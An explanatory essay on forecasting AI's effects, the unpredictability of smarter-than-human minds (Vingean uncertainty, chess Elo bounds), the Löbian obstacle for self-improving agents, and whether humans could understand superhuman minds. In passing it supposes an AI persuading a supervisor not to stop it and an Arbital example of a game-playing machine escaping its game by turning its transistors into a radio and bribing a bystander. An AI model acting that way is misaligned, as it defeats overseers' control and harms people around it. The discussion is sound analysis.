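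Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also defend the part of the view that concerns institutions. They criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress. This is a good criticism of forecasts that leave institutions out, but it doesn't establish that institutions will react to a new kind of mind at the same speed or in the same way as they reacted to electricity.

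### Replies from those who expect a break

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology essay. By their account, he considered recursive self-improvement a central point of disagreement and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They answered that they had said little about it because they don't expect it to overcome the bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

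That answer works better for hospitals than for AI companies. A company that builds a system able to do AI research can use it immediately, without a regulator's approval or a customer's consent. Adoption would therefore be fastest in AI research, the field where it matters most who does the inventing. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, with AI systems making up most of it. Narayanan granted in his keynote that AI researchers and software engineers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

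A workforce can grow without becoming smarter. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that within a few years AI models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of processors together. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. If he is right, the drift in Farmer and Lafond's equation could steepen for a while in AI and perhaps in other fields, but the same kind of people would still be choosing the experiments.

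Some people in the industry think the singularity has already begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026. Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" and says AI is starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that AI could soon become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field.

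Wang's prediction is about who does the inventing, so if it came true it would remove the forecaster's most important assumption. The evidence for it is still thin. According to Common Dreams, he was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's AI model Claude. Clark and Wang know the newest systems better than most outsiders do, but they work for companies that sell them.

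### What would tell the views apart

A more capable AI model would not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view, and that a disappointing model should not make anyone accept it. This is consistent, since they predict slow effects, not slow research, but it means critics have to look for evidence outside the laboratory.

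Narayanan and Kapoor proposed two tests of ability, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at either task. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, without selection for the best possible forecasting, so there is little reason to think they have come near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. They also argued that enormous amounts of computation don't help much in forecasting, unlike in chess, and that good teams already come close to the lowest error possible with the available data.

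A fair contest could settle the point about forecasting. If machines clearly and repeatedly beat the best teams using the same data, the teams were not as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor believed. But a superb forecasting program would still be a tool if people decided what to do with its forecasts. The persuasion test bears more directly on human control, since a machine that could talk people into harming themselves could probably persuade a supervisor not to stop it. It is also harder to judge, because someone who gives money to a charity after talking with a machine may have acted sensibly.

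Narayanan also seems to have accepted a more everyday test. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But people could disagree about whether an assistant that can book a holiday is general enough.

Costs would provide a better test, because analysts can write down their forecasts in advance. Someone could apply Farmer and Lafond's method today to several dozen unrelated products, such as batteries, fertiliser and medical scanners, and publish the predicted cost range for each year up to 2040. If AI is a normal technology, most costs should stay within their ranges, with a few breaks like those already seen when humans did the research. One steep fall would prove little, since the cost of DNA sequencing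 fell by more than half per year with humans in charge. If machines have replaced people as the main source of new ideas, many unrelated costs should leave their ranges within a few years of one another, and the breaks should be largest where AI systems choose what to try next. Even this would not prove that the machines were smarter than people, because millions of artificial researchers of ordinary ability might have the same effect.

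## Why a smarter mind's choices cannot be fully predicted

A forecaster who has no past record of a smarter mind might try to predict its decisions one at a time, as a chess player tries to guess an opponent's next move. A short argument shows that this can't always work. Yudkowsky published versions of it in two blog posts in October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. It also appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which he contributed. The usual example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997:

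1. Suppose an amateur could foresee Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. She could then play that move herself whenever she faced the position.
3. She would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. She doesn't play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So there are positions in which she can't foresee its move.

The argument does not depend on how Deep Blue works, so it applies to any task at which one mind is better than another. It also applies to Deep Blue's programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee all its moves when they built a machine that played better chess than they did. Campbell's objection to Vinge's story has the same structure, with an author in place of the amateur.

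In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) applies the argument to every decision a superintelligence makes. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict those decisions could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This reasoning is somewhat incomplete because it leaves out how long the prediction takes and what tools the person has.

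Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes a more careful claim, which covers only predictions that people make without a machine's help. This limit matters because, as a reader comments below the entry, someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work, and would in effect be a very slow computer running the program. The argument therefore concerns people who have to predict with their own abilities in the time available.

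If the other mind is only faster, the main obstacle to predicting it is time. A person could think the same thoughts, but she would need 58 days to match five seconds of thinking by a mind a million times faster. If the other mind is better in kind, she could still carry out each step of its program on paper, but she might not understand the purpose of any step.

### Why the result is easier to foresee than the moves

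Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which come from the results of past games. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's expected score in a game is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. At a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 0.09. At 800 points it is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps from a single win or two draws. A spectator who knows only the ratings can bet on the stronger player with great confidence, even if she couldn't guess most of the moves.

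Gaps of this size exist between people and chess programs, which are usually called engines. *Just how good are modern chess computers* gives Stockfish 8, the leading engine of 2016, a rating of about 3,370. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2,882, so the formula gives him an expected score of a little over 0.05 against Stockfish 8. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines.

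Vingean uncertainty means being able to predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions but not the actions themselves. According to Arbital, as a program gets better at a task, people become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The entry notes that this contradicts the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Yudkowsky reached the idea by asking what it meant to believe that Kasparov played better chess than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. He was too weak a player to tell their styles apart. He could predict either man's next move only by guessing the best move, so he would make the same prediction for both in any given position. As *Belief in Intelligence* explains, his belief affected only the outcome he expected, which was that Kasparov would beat Mr. G. A few games could prove him wrong,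 so the belief had some content.

One commenter on that post objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that someone who knows the chances of each bounce can work out where the ball will finish, but the same calculation would give the wrong answer for Kasparov.

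Arbital shows why with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. A human player estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about the next move whichever program she is playing, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

Suppose she assigns a total probability of 10% in each position to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue's search finds something in them that she missed. In a 40-move game, RandomBlue will play about four of these moves, and the chance that it plays none is about 1.5%. Most will be real blunders, because RandomBlue picks them by chance, whereas Deep Blue plays such a move only if its search rates it above every alternative. She should therefore lower her estimate of her own chances after a surprising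 move from Deep Blue and raise it after one from RandomBlue.

Readers of *Expected Creative Surprises* raised two objections to a similar example, in which a program imitates Kasparov by picking moves at random according to the probabilities Yudkowsky gives them. One was that if Yudkowsky was sure Kasparov would never open with some dreadful move, he should have given it zero probability, and then the imitator would never play it either. This is correct, but it helps only with moves Yudkowsky can confidently rule out. He can't tell which of the other unlikely moves are brilliant and which are terrible, so he has to give some probability to both.

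The second objection was that surprising moves also make the outcome more predictable when an opponent plays at random, because each strange move makes the opponent's defeat more certain. A surprising move is therefore a sign of strength only if the spectator already has good reason to think the player is strong.

The March 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol illustrates how hard it is to predict a stronger player's moves. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to some of the professionals commenting on it, and AlphaGo estimated that a human professional would play it about once in ten thousand times. AlphaGo won the game. Afterward, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* how AlphaGo's games seemed even to human players although the machine won in the end. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo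 had rated unlikely, and the program replied with several odd moves that were in fact bad, and lost. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partially invalidated his piece. A strange move by AlphaGo could therefore be either a good move that observers did not understand or a mistake.

Luck also affects how predictable the result is. According to a post on Lichess, a chess website, chess players rarely lose to much weaker opponents, while poker players often do because nobody controls the cards. If a smarter-than-human mind played one hand of poker, its moves would be hard to predict, and knowing it was the better player would make the result only slightly easier to predict. Its winnings over ten thousand hands would be much more predictable. Anyone who applies Vingean uncertainty to business or war therefore has to consider how much of the outcome depends on luck.

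### How much unpredictability the argument proves

The copying argument shows that the amateur's predictions must sometimes fail. It is possible to calculate how often.

Suppose that for each move, the chance that she predicts the engine's choice wrongly is at most ε. She plays against the engine and always makes the move she predicts it would make in her place, for a game in which she has T moves. Until her first wrong prediction, the game is the same as one in which the engine plays both sides. If the engine plays itself and the sides take turns with White, each side scores 1/2 on average. The chance that at least one of her T predictions is wrong is at most Tε, because the chance that any of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Even if every wrong prediction cost her a whole point, her average score would be at least

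1/2 − Tε

Her true score S can't be lower than this, since otherwise she could improve it by copying. So ε must be at least (1/2 − S)/T. At a gap of 800 points, S is about 0.01, so in a game of 40 moves ε is at least 0.49/40, or about 1.2%.

So she can't foresee 99 of every 100 moves. If she could, copying them would give her a score of at least 0.1, ten times her actual score. But the argument doesn't rule out her foreseeing 98 of every 100, which most people would call very good prediction.

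The minimum is this low partly because the calculation makes no assumption about when the wrong predictions occur. In the worst case for her, each one spoils a different game. If they occurred independently of each other and of how the game would otherwise have gone, the chance of predicting all 40 moves correctly would be (1 − ε)⁴⁰. Her score from copying would be at least half of that, and ε would have to be at least 9% to bring her score down to 0.01. The table gives both minimums for several rating gaps, again with 40 moves.

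| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Lowest possible error rate | Lowest possible error rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 0.09 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 1.2% | 14.4% |

Without the assumption of independence, the minimum never exceeds 1/(2T), which is 1.25% for 40 moves, even against an opponent who wins every game. The copying argument alone gives no reason to think that smarter minds are much harder to predict. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The values in the last column do rise with the gap, so something like his rule may be true, but confirming it would require evidence about how people's errors are distributed. Real errors are probably not independent. A player who easily foresees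 a recapture may mispredict several moves in a row in a complicated position.

The bound also shrinks as the number of decisions grows. In a contest of 10,000 decisions, the minimum can't exceed 0.005%. People might then predict almost everything a smarter rival did and still lose, because they missed the few decisions that mattered.

People's predictions of a chess engine's moves are much worse than the argument requires. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who screens tournament games for cheating, has measured how often people choose an engine's first-choice move. The world's leading grandmasters do so a little over half the time, excluding opening moves they know by heart. If a grandmaster's own choice is also their best guess at the engine's, they are wrong more than 40% of the time. This exaggerates how badly they misjudge positions, because an engine often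 rates two moves as almost equal, and picking the second loses almost nothing. A grandmaster who knew the engine's tendencies and was trying to predict its moves might also do somewhat better. Even so, most of the unpredictability of chess engines comes from features of chess and of human players that aren't part of the copying argument.

### Where the argument doesn't apply

The fourth step of the argument, that the amateur plays worse than the machine, is false for simple enough problems. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person also plays perfectly. Hard problems often have simple parts. A chess engine that can checkmate on its next move will normally do so, and an engineer of any intelligence who needs the sum of 17 and 25 will use 42.

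Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that even a machine for playing noughts and crosses is part of the real world. Its hypothetical example is a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but a player's options are simple only while the player keeps to the game.

Being unable to predict a mind also doesn't show that it is smarter, because equally strong chess players surprise each other all the time. According to Arbital, an AI system may search among options that people find hard to handle and still be less competent overall than people are. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI programs can be seen this way.

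Vingean uncertainty is less useful when nobody knows what the smarter mind wants. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. If a stranger were driving, knowing that the driver was skilled would help him little in predicting where he would end up. A chess player's aim is known from the rules, but a smarter-than-human mind with unknown aims might be unpredictable in both its actions and their results.

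A commenter on the same post saw nothing strange in the airport example and compared it to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the room's temperature, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter had a point, because any system that keeps correcting its course towards a target can have results that are more predictable than its actions, and a thermostat does this with almost no intelligence. Intelligence adds the ability to get round obstacles that nobody planned for.

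People may recognise a solution they couldn't have foreseen. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. The copying argument applies only to finding answers, so people may still be able to check much of a smarter mind's work.

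An Arbital entry calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people wouldn't recognise as good even when they saw them in advance. Its example is people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. They could still switch the machine on and feel the cold air. That test would be acceptable for an air conditioner but dangerous for a plan that people can try only once.

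### Trusting a smarter successor

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations and ranked them, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Arbital uses the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about a mind, possibly one's own future mind, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Another entry, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she wouldn't take the minute if she expected to spend it trying to lose.

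In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this a technical problem about self-improving AI systems. Such a system has to decide whether to build or become a smarter successor. It has to reason about that successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle and argue that formal models of self-improving agents should reflect it.

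They point out that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not. In that model, the agent gives each option a a value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent chooses a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. It then picks the option with the highest value. The model puts no limit on how much the agent can calculate. If one option is to build a successor, an ideal agent can find the probabilities by working out everything the successor would do. A real agent that is less intelligent than its successor can't do this.

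Fallenstein and Soares therefore review research on agents that use formal proofs, since a proof can cover actions that nobody has foreseen. For example, suppose a chess program checks every move against the rules before playing it. A programmer can prove that the program will never make an illegal move, without knowing any of the moves it will make. In the same way, an agent could try to prove that for every action x, if the successor takes x, then x is safe. Arbital describes this as a rule that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there exists".

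A person who doesn't know which action a machine will take may still be able to prove something about all the actions it could take. This weakens a conclusion that Yampolskiy draws from his proof, that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. To prove that a machine acting in the world is safe, someone would also have to define "safe" exactly and describe the world accurately enough for the safety proof to apply. That may well be impossible, but its impossibility doesn't follow from the machine being smarter.

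Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The first agent knows this, but to conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both agents use the same axioms, the first would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion, such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. Martin Löb extended the result in 1955, showing that such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X.

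*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* reports Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's result that an agent can formally trust only the conclusions of agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own. If an agent started with ten extra layers of axioms, each asserting that the layer below is reliable, and each successor had one layer fewer, ten generations of successors could be approved. The tenth would have no extra layers left, so it could not approve a successor in this way.

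"Weaker" here refers only to what the axioms can prove. The successor could still be smarter in every practical sense, running a thousand times faster, knowing far more and finding proofs that the first agent would never have found. The obstacle also arises when the successor is no smarter, since an agent of this kind can't approve even an exact copy of itself. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes basic trust in one's successors as necessary but tricky. Logicians have proposed relaxed axioms that avoid the problem.

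Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real AI systems to rely entirely on proofs. In their abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they defend the approach as "the best currently available formal model of abstract reasoning" and hope that it will lead to insights for more realistic ones.

Engineers have since built self-improving systems mostly by trial and error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such systems, cites the 2015 report alongside work such as Promptbreeder, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score well on training problems. This kind of testing avoids Löb's theorem because it involves no proofs, but it also gives much weaker grounds for trust. A good score shows that the new version solved problems whose answers somebody could check, but people would build a smarter successor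 to work on problems that nobody has been able to solve.

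## Whether humans could understand smarter minds

The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in the 1998 exchange that understanding something doesn't always make it predictable. Seismologists know fairly well why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next one will strike. Similarly, a chess player who can't foresee an engine's moves can often see why they worked by replaying the game. So even if nobody could foresee what a smarter-than-human mind would do, people might understand it afterwards, or once the mind had explained it to them, though Vinge thought they would not.

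### The goldfish comparison

Vinge stated the strong form of his claim to Kelly (1995) in *Singular Visionary*. He said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and that the closest analogy was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom.

He explained the difference from earlier inventions in the interview that Lightspeed reprinted. If someone brought Mark Twain into the 21st century with a time machine, Twain would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Twain would only need information, and he already knew about telegraphs, share prices and machines that lost their investors a lot of money. More time and a better teacher wouldn't help a goldfish, because it lacks the ability to use the information.

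The strong claim is that people would be to smarter minds as goldfish are to people, and that some of what those minds thought and did would remain meaningless to a human no matter how patiently someone explained it.

Vinge made an exception for people who became smarter themselves. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), a blog's copy of the same interview, he recalls a friend in robotics who accepted all his claims except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said that anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would understand it, and that he intended to do so. Vinge doubted that someone who did this would remain the same person, a point he also made against Lorrey's "horizon". He told Kelly that enough growth would be like emptying a thimble of indigo dye into the Atlantic.

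Vinge gave less argument than one might expect for a gap as wide as the one in the goldfish comparison. In his 1993 essay, he reasoned that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. But this is an argument about speed. People can study a fast mind's work at leisure, just as a biologist can slow down a film of a hummingbird, so incomprehensible thoughts would require strong superhumanity, not just greater speed.

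### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the comparison tacitly assumed that all creatures fall on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand anything about a creature much higher on it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand smarter creatures for a particular reason that doesn't apply to people.

Hanson's argument starts with language. He suggested that the most important recent step in evolution came when our ancestors acquired a general ability to use language, perhaps because life in large tribes required them to keep track of who said what about whom. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and far more restricted ones. A honeybee's dance tells other bees the direction and distance of food, but it can't express that the food was better last year or that another bee is mistaken. People can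 say both, and can also describe how bees dance.

Animals have impressive skills, but they have very little ability to abstract from their experience or communicate it. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, not because the gap in intelligence is so large. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Humans can think abstractly, and they have learned a good deal about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

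Hanson allowed that the best account of some future mind might need new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or that no one could explain them. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also thought that the limits of one person's understanding don't limit humanity, since groups already manage systems too complex for any single member. He concluded that the future gets gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no sharp point beyond which people can foresee nothing.

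This is a good answer to the goldfish analogy because humans, unlike goldfish, can ask questions, but it has three weak points.

The answer depends largely on what "general nature" means. Engineers know how they trained a large neural network, what arithmetic it performs and what they rewarded it for, but they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. They understand the network in Hanson's sense, but not in the sense that matters to someone about to act on its answer. Hanson also wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs can understand almost anything that people explain to them in enough detail. If storing and manipulating a description counts as understanding, humans will surely understand smarter minds, but Vinge never denied that people could store and manipulate such descriptions.

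There might also be another line beyond the one Hanson draws between general and restricted minds. A goldfish doesn't know that it lacks abstract thought, and people might also lack an ability they can't name. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, since they started one about as soon as they were able to. His argument doesn't show that another line exists, but it makes it less likely that human intelligence is the highest possible.

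Hanson's argument doesn't cover an intuitive understanding of what it is like to be a smarter mind. Bostrom remarked in 1998 that people might know exactly what a future mind was trying to achieve and still lack this understanding. In that sense, he granted, the mind could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

### The argument from universality

Damien Sullivan defended a stronger version of Hanson's view with an idea from computing. In 1936 Turing described a machine that follows a finite table of rules and writes on an unlimited paper tape. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any calculation that any other can. So a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any calculation that a superhuman computer can, just as they could work through Deep Blue's program by hand.

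Sullivan was replying to Yudkowsky's early claims about "Powers", superhuman minds that might work out why anything exists. He imagined human knowledge as a branching tree inside a square that contains every truth. A newborn Power might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as people find counting, and could quickly grow several more layers of branches. Sullivan thought that a broad-minded human with enough time might still be able to follow each new branch. He compared the difference between the two to that between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that anything stands above people in that way, though he added that he might never know if he were wrong.

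As a more concrete example, the novelist Greg Egan said that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. That exception matters a lot, because a person who needs forty years to follow a plan can't object to it before it happens.

Very simple systems can also be universal in this sense. The mathematician Stephen Wolfram's Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour patterns, so the rule fits in a table with eight entries. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Nobody thinks the table understands number theory when the cells are testing whether a number is prime. A person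 might likewise work through a superhuman program by hand without understanding it, so Turing's result can't establish that people could understand every mind.

The physicist David Deutsch avoids part of this objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by claiming universality for explanation as well as calculation. He points out that systems tend to jump to universality rather than reach it gradually. A script with one picture per word needs a new picture for each new word, whereas an alphabet can spell any word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. He thinks human minds made a similar jump and became able to explain anything that has an explanation. If so, there is no higher level for another mind to reach. Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that the singularity could produce minds superhuman in kind. He expects computers to give people more speed and working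 memory, which would close any remaining gap.

Deutsch also argues that calling something forever beyond human understanding means claiming that the world isn't explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. But something might have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and humans can't. He has no theorem about explanation to match Turing's about calculation. His evidence is the record of science, which is impressive but includes only things that people managed to explain.

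### A proof too long to read

Sullivan and Deutsch treat time and memory as minor limits, but a proof about colouring numbers shows how much they can matter. The problem is to colour each whole number from 1 upwards red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

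A child could follow any single step of the proof. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, because 3² + 4² = 5² and the three numbers can't all be the same colour. If 5 is blue, then 12 and 13 can't both be blue, because 5² + 12² = 13². The program chose colours for some numbers, followed the consequences until another number could be neither red nor blue, and ruled those choices out. The numbers up to 7,825 have about 10²³⁵⁵ possible colourings, far too many to try one at a time, so the program split the problem into about a million cases and looked for a contradiction in each. The full proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

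Hanson's point about groups helps only a little. A quarter of a million people could read the proof in a year and each vouch for one part, but no reader would understand the whole proof, however many were added. They would all know that the limit is 7,825 without being able to explain why it is that number.

Some provable statements have no short proof, so even a cleverer mathematician could not find one that fits on a page. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could work out from n. A computer could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every string of symbols up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. So for any such limit, there are provable statements whose shortest proofs exceed it.

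This result applies to every mind. But minds would reach the limit at different points, and a larger mind might be able to consider all at once an argument that a person could only consider in parts. Sullivan's two computers differ in memory by a factor of about 4,000. He conceded that there could be ideas whose parts people lack the memory to hold, and a person who wanted to understand such an idea would still be unable to, even though the obstacle is only one of size.

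### McGinn's closed questions

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a reason to expect limits on human understanding that more time and memory would not remove. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans some that monkeys cannot. He thought it would be strange if this series ended with a species that could grasp everything.

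McGinn's example was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains why brains produce experience, and asked how people could ever form an idea of it. When they look inward, they find their experiences but nothing about how the brain produces them. When they study the brain from outside, they find cells and signals arranged in space, and nothing in that arrangement looks like an experience. Inference doesn't help either, because scientists introduce new concepts to explain what they observe, and they can explain observations of cells with more facts about cells. McGinn concluded that people have no way to form an idea of the property. He insisted that it was not supernatural and that a mind built differently might find it simple, a possibility that Deutsch's argument leaves out.

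Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey fails to understand electrons partly because it can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people easily understand McGinn's question. This difference favours Hanson, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

McGinn's case is hard to use as evidence about smarter minds. Failing to answer a question doesn't show whether it is closed to humans or just difficult, and philosophers have been wrong before about what science could never find out. In 1835 Auguste Comte claimed that humans could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about thirty years astronomers were determining it from starlight. McGinn's argument would also bear on Vinge's claim only if smarter minds relied heavily on ideas closed to humans. Most of what they built and decided might depend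 on nothing more than long calculations.

### What Vinge conceded

In his replies to the 1998 commentaries, Vinge observed that critics of the singularity used to doubt that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but now most often objected to the idea that superhumans would be unknowable. That was still his intuition, though he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could grasp higher minds in a general way, perhaps slowly. He also acknowledged that several of his reasons depended on guesses about what superhuman minds would be like, especially comparisons with distributed computer systems.

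Vinge conceded that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human intellect. In people, too, awareness is probably a small part of what the mind does, and they rely on the rest for creativity and much else. He borrowed Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind as a society of simple agents and imagined one agent at the top making the decisions, with a vastly more complicated society beneath it. Such a mind would be a lot like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

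People could presumably converse with a smarter-than-human mind, which a goldfish can't do with a person, but they might learn less from it than they hoped. Someone who recognises a friend across a street can't say how she did it, and the smarter mind might be just as unable to say how it knew that a bridge would fall or a treaty would fail. Even if people understood the top-level agent they were talking to, most of the mind would remain unexplained.

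Vinge also attached a short scenario from 1996, which he offered with a smile as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It starts from bacteria, which pass genes to each other so freely that even the losers contribute to later solutions, and from business corporations, whose knowledge can outlast them. He imagined a worldwide network of superhuman minds that merged to work on large problems and then split into smaller minds, some only human in size. The scenario is odd, but readers can follow it easily, which counts a little in Hanson's favour.

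Hanson accepted the milder claim in a post of 7 September 1998. Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He granted that future technology might allow styles of thought radically different from ours. He still disagreed with Vinge about how soon and how fast this would happen. He thought most people would agree that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improvement, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By 16 September he was less patient, and in a message that Finney and colleagues include, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

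He had a point, because "less understandable" can describe almost anything, including a tax code. Vinge didn't retreat completely, either. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he still believed more strongly than most people that we can't see past the singularity. He added that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

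### What people have learned from chess and Go programs

No machine is generally smarter than people, but some are far better than people at a single game, and researchers have tested whether experts can learn from them. The evidence only covers games, where each side's aim is known and a move is good or bad for definite reasons. Still, it is based on observation, unlike arguments that compare humans to goldfish.

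AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas inside it that human players didn't have. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones and if an earlier, weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

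Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's moves shown, and solved new ones. All four did better on the last set than on the first, though some improved much more than others. The test had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with an unfamiliar type of puzzle. Still, the players apparently learned something from AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words.

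Schut and colleagues' experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge. But the researchers had discarded every concept that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show how much of the rest people could learn.

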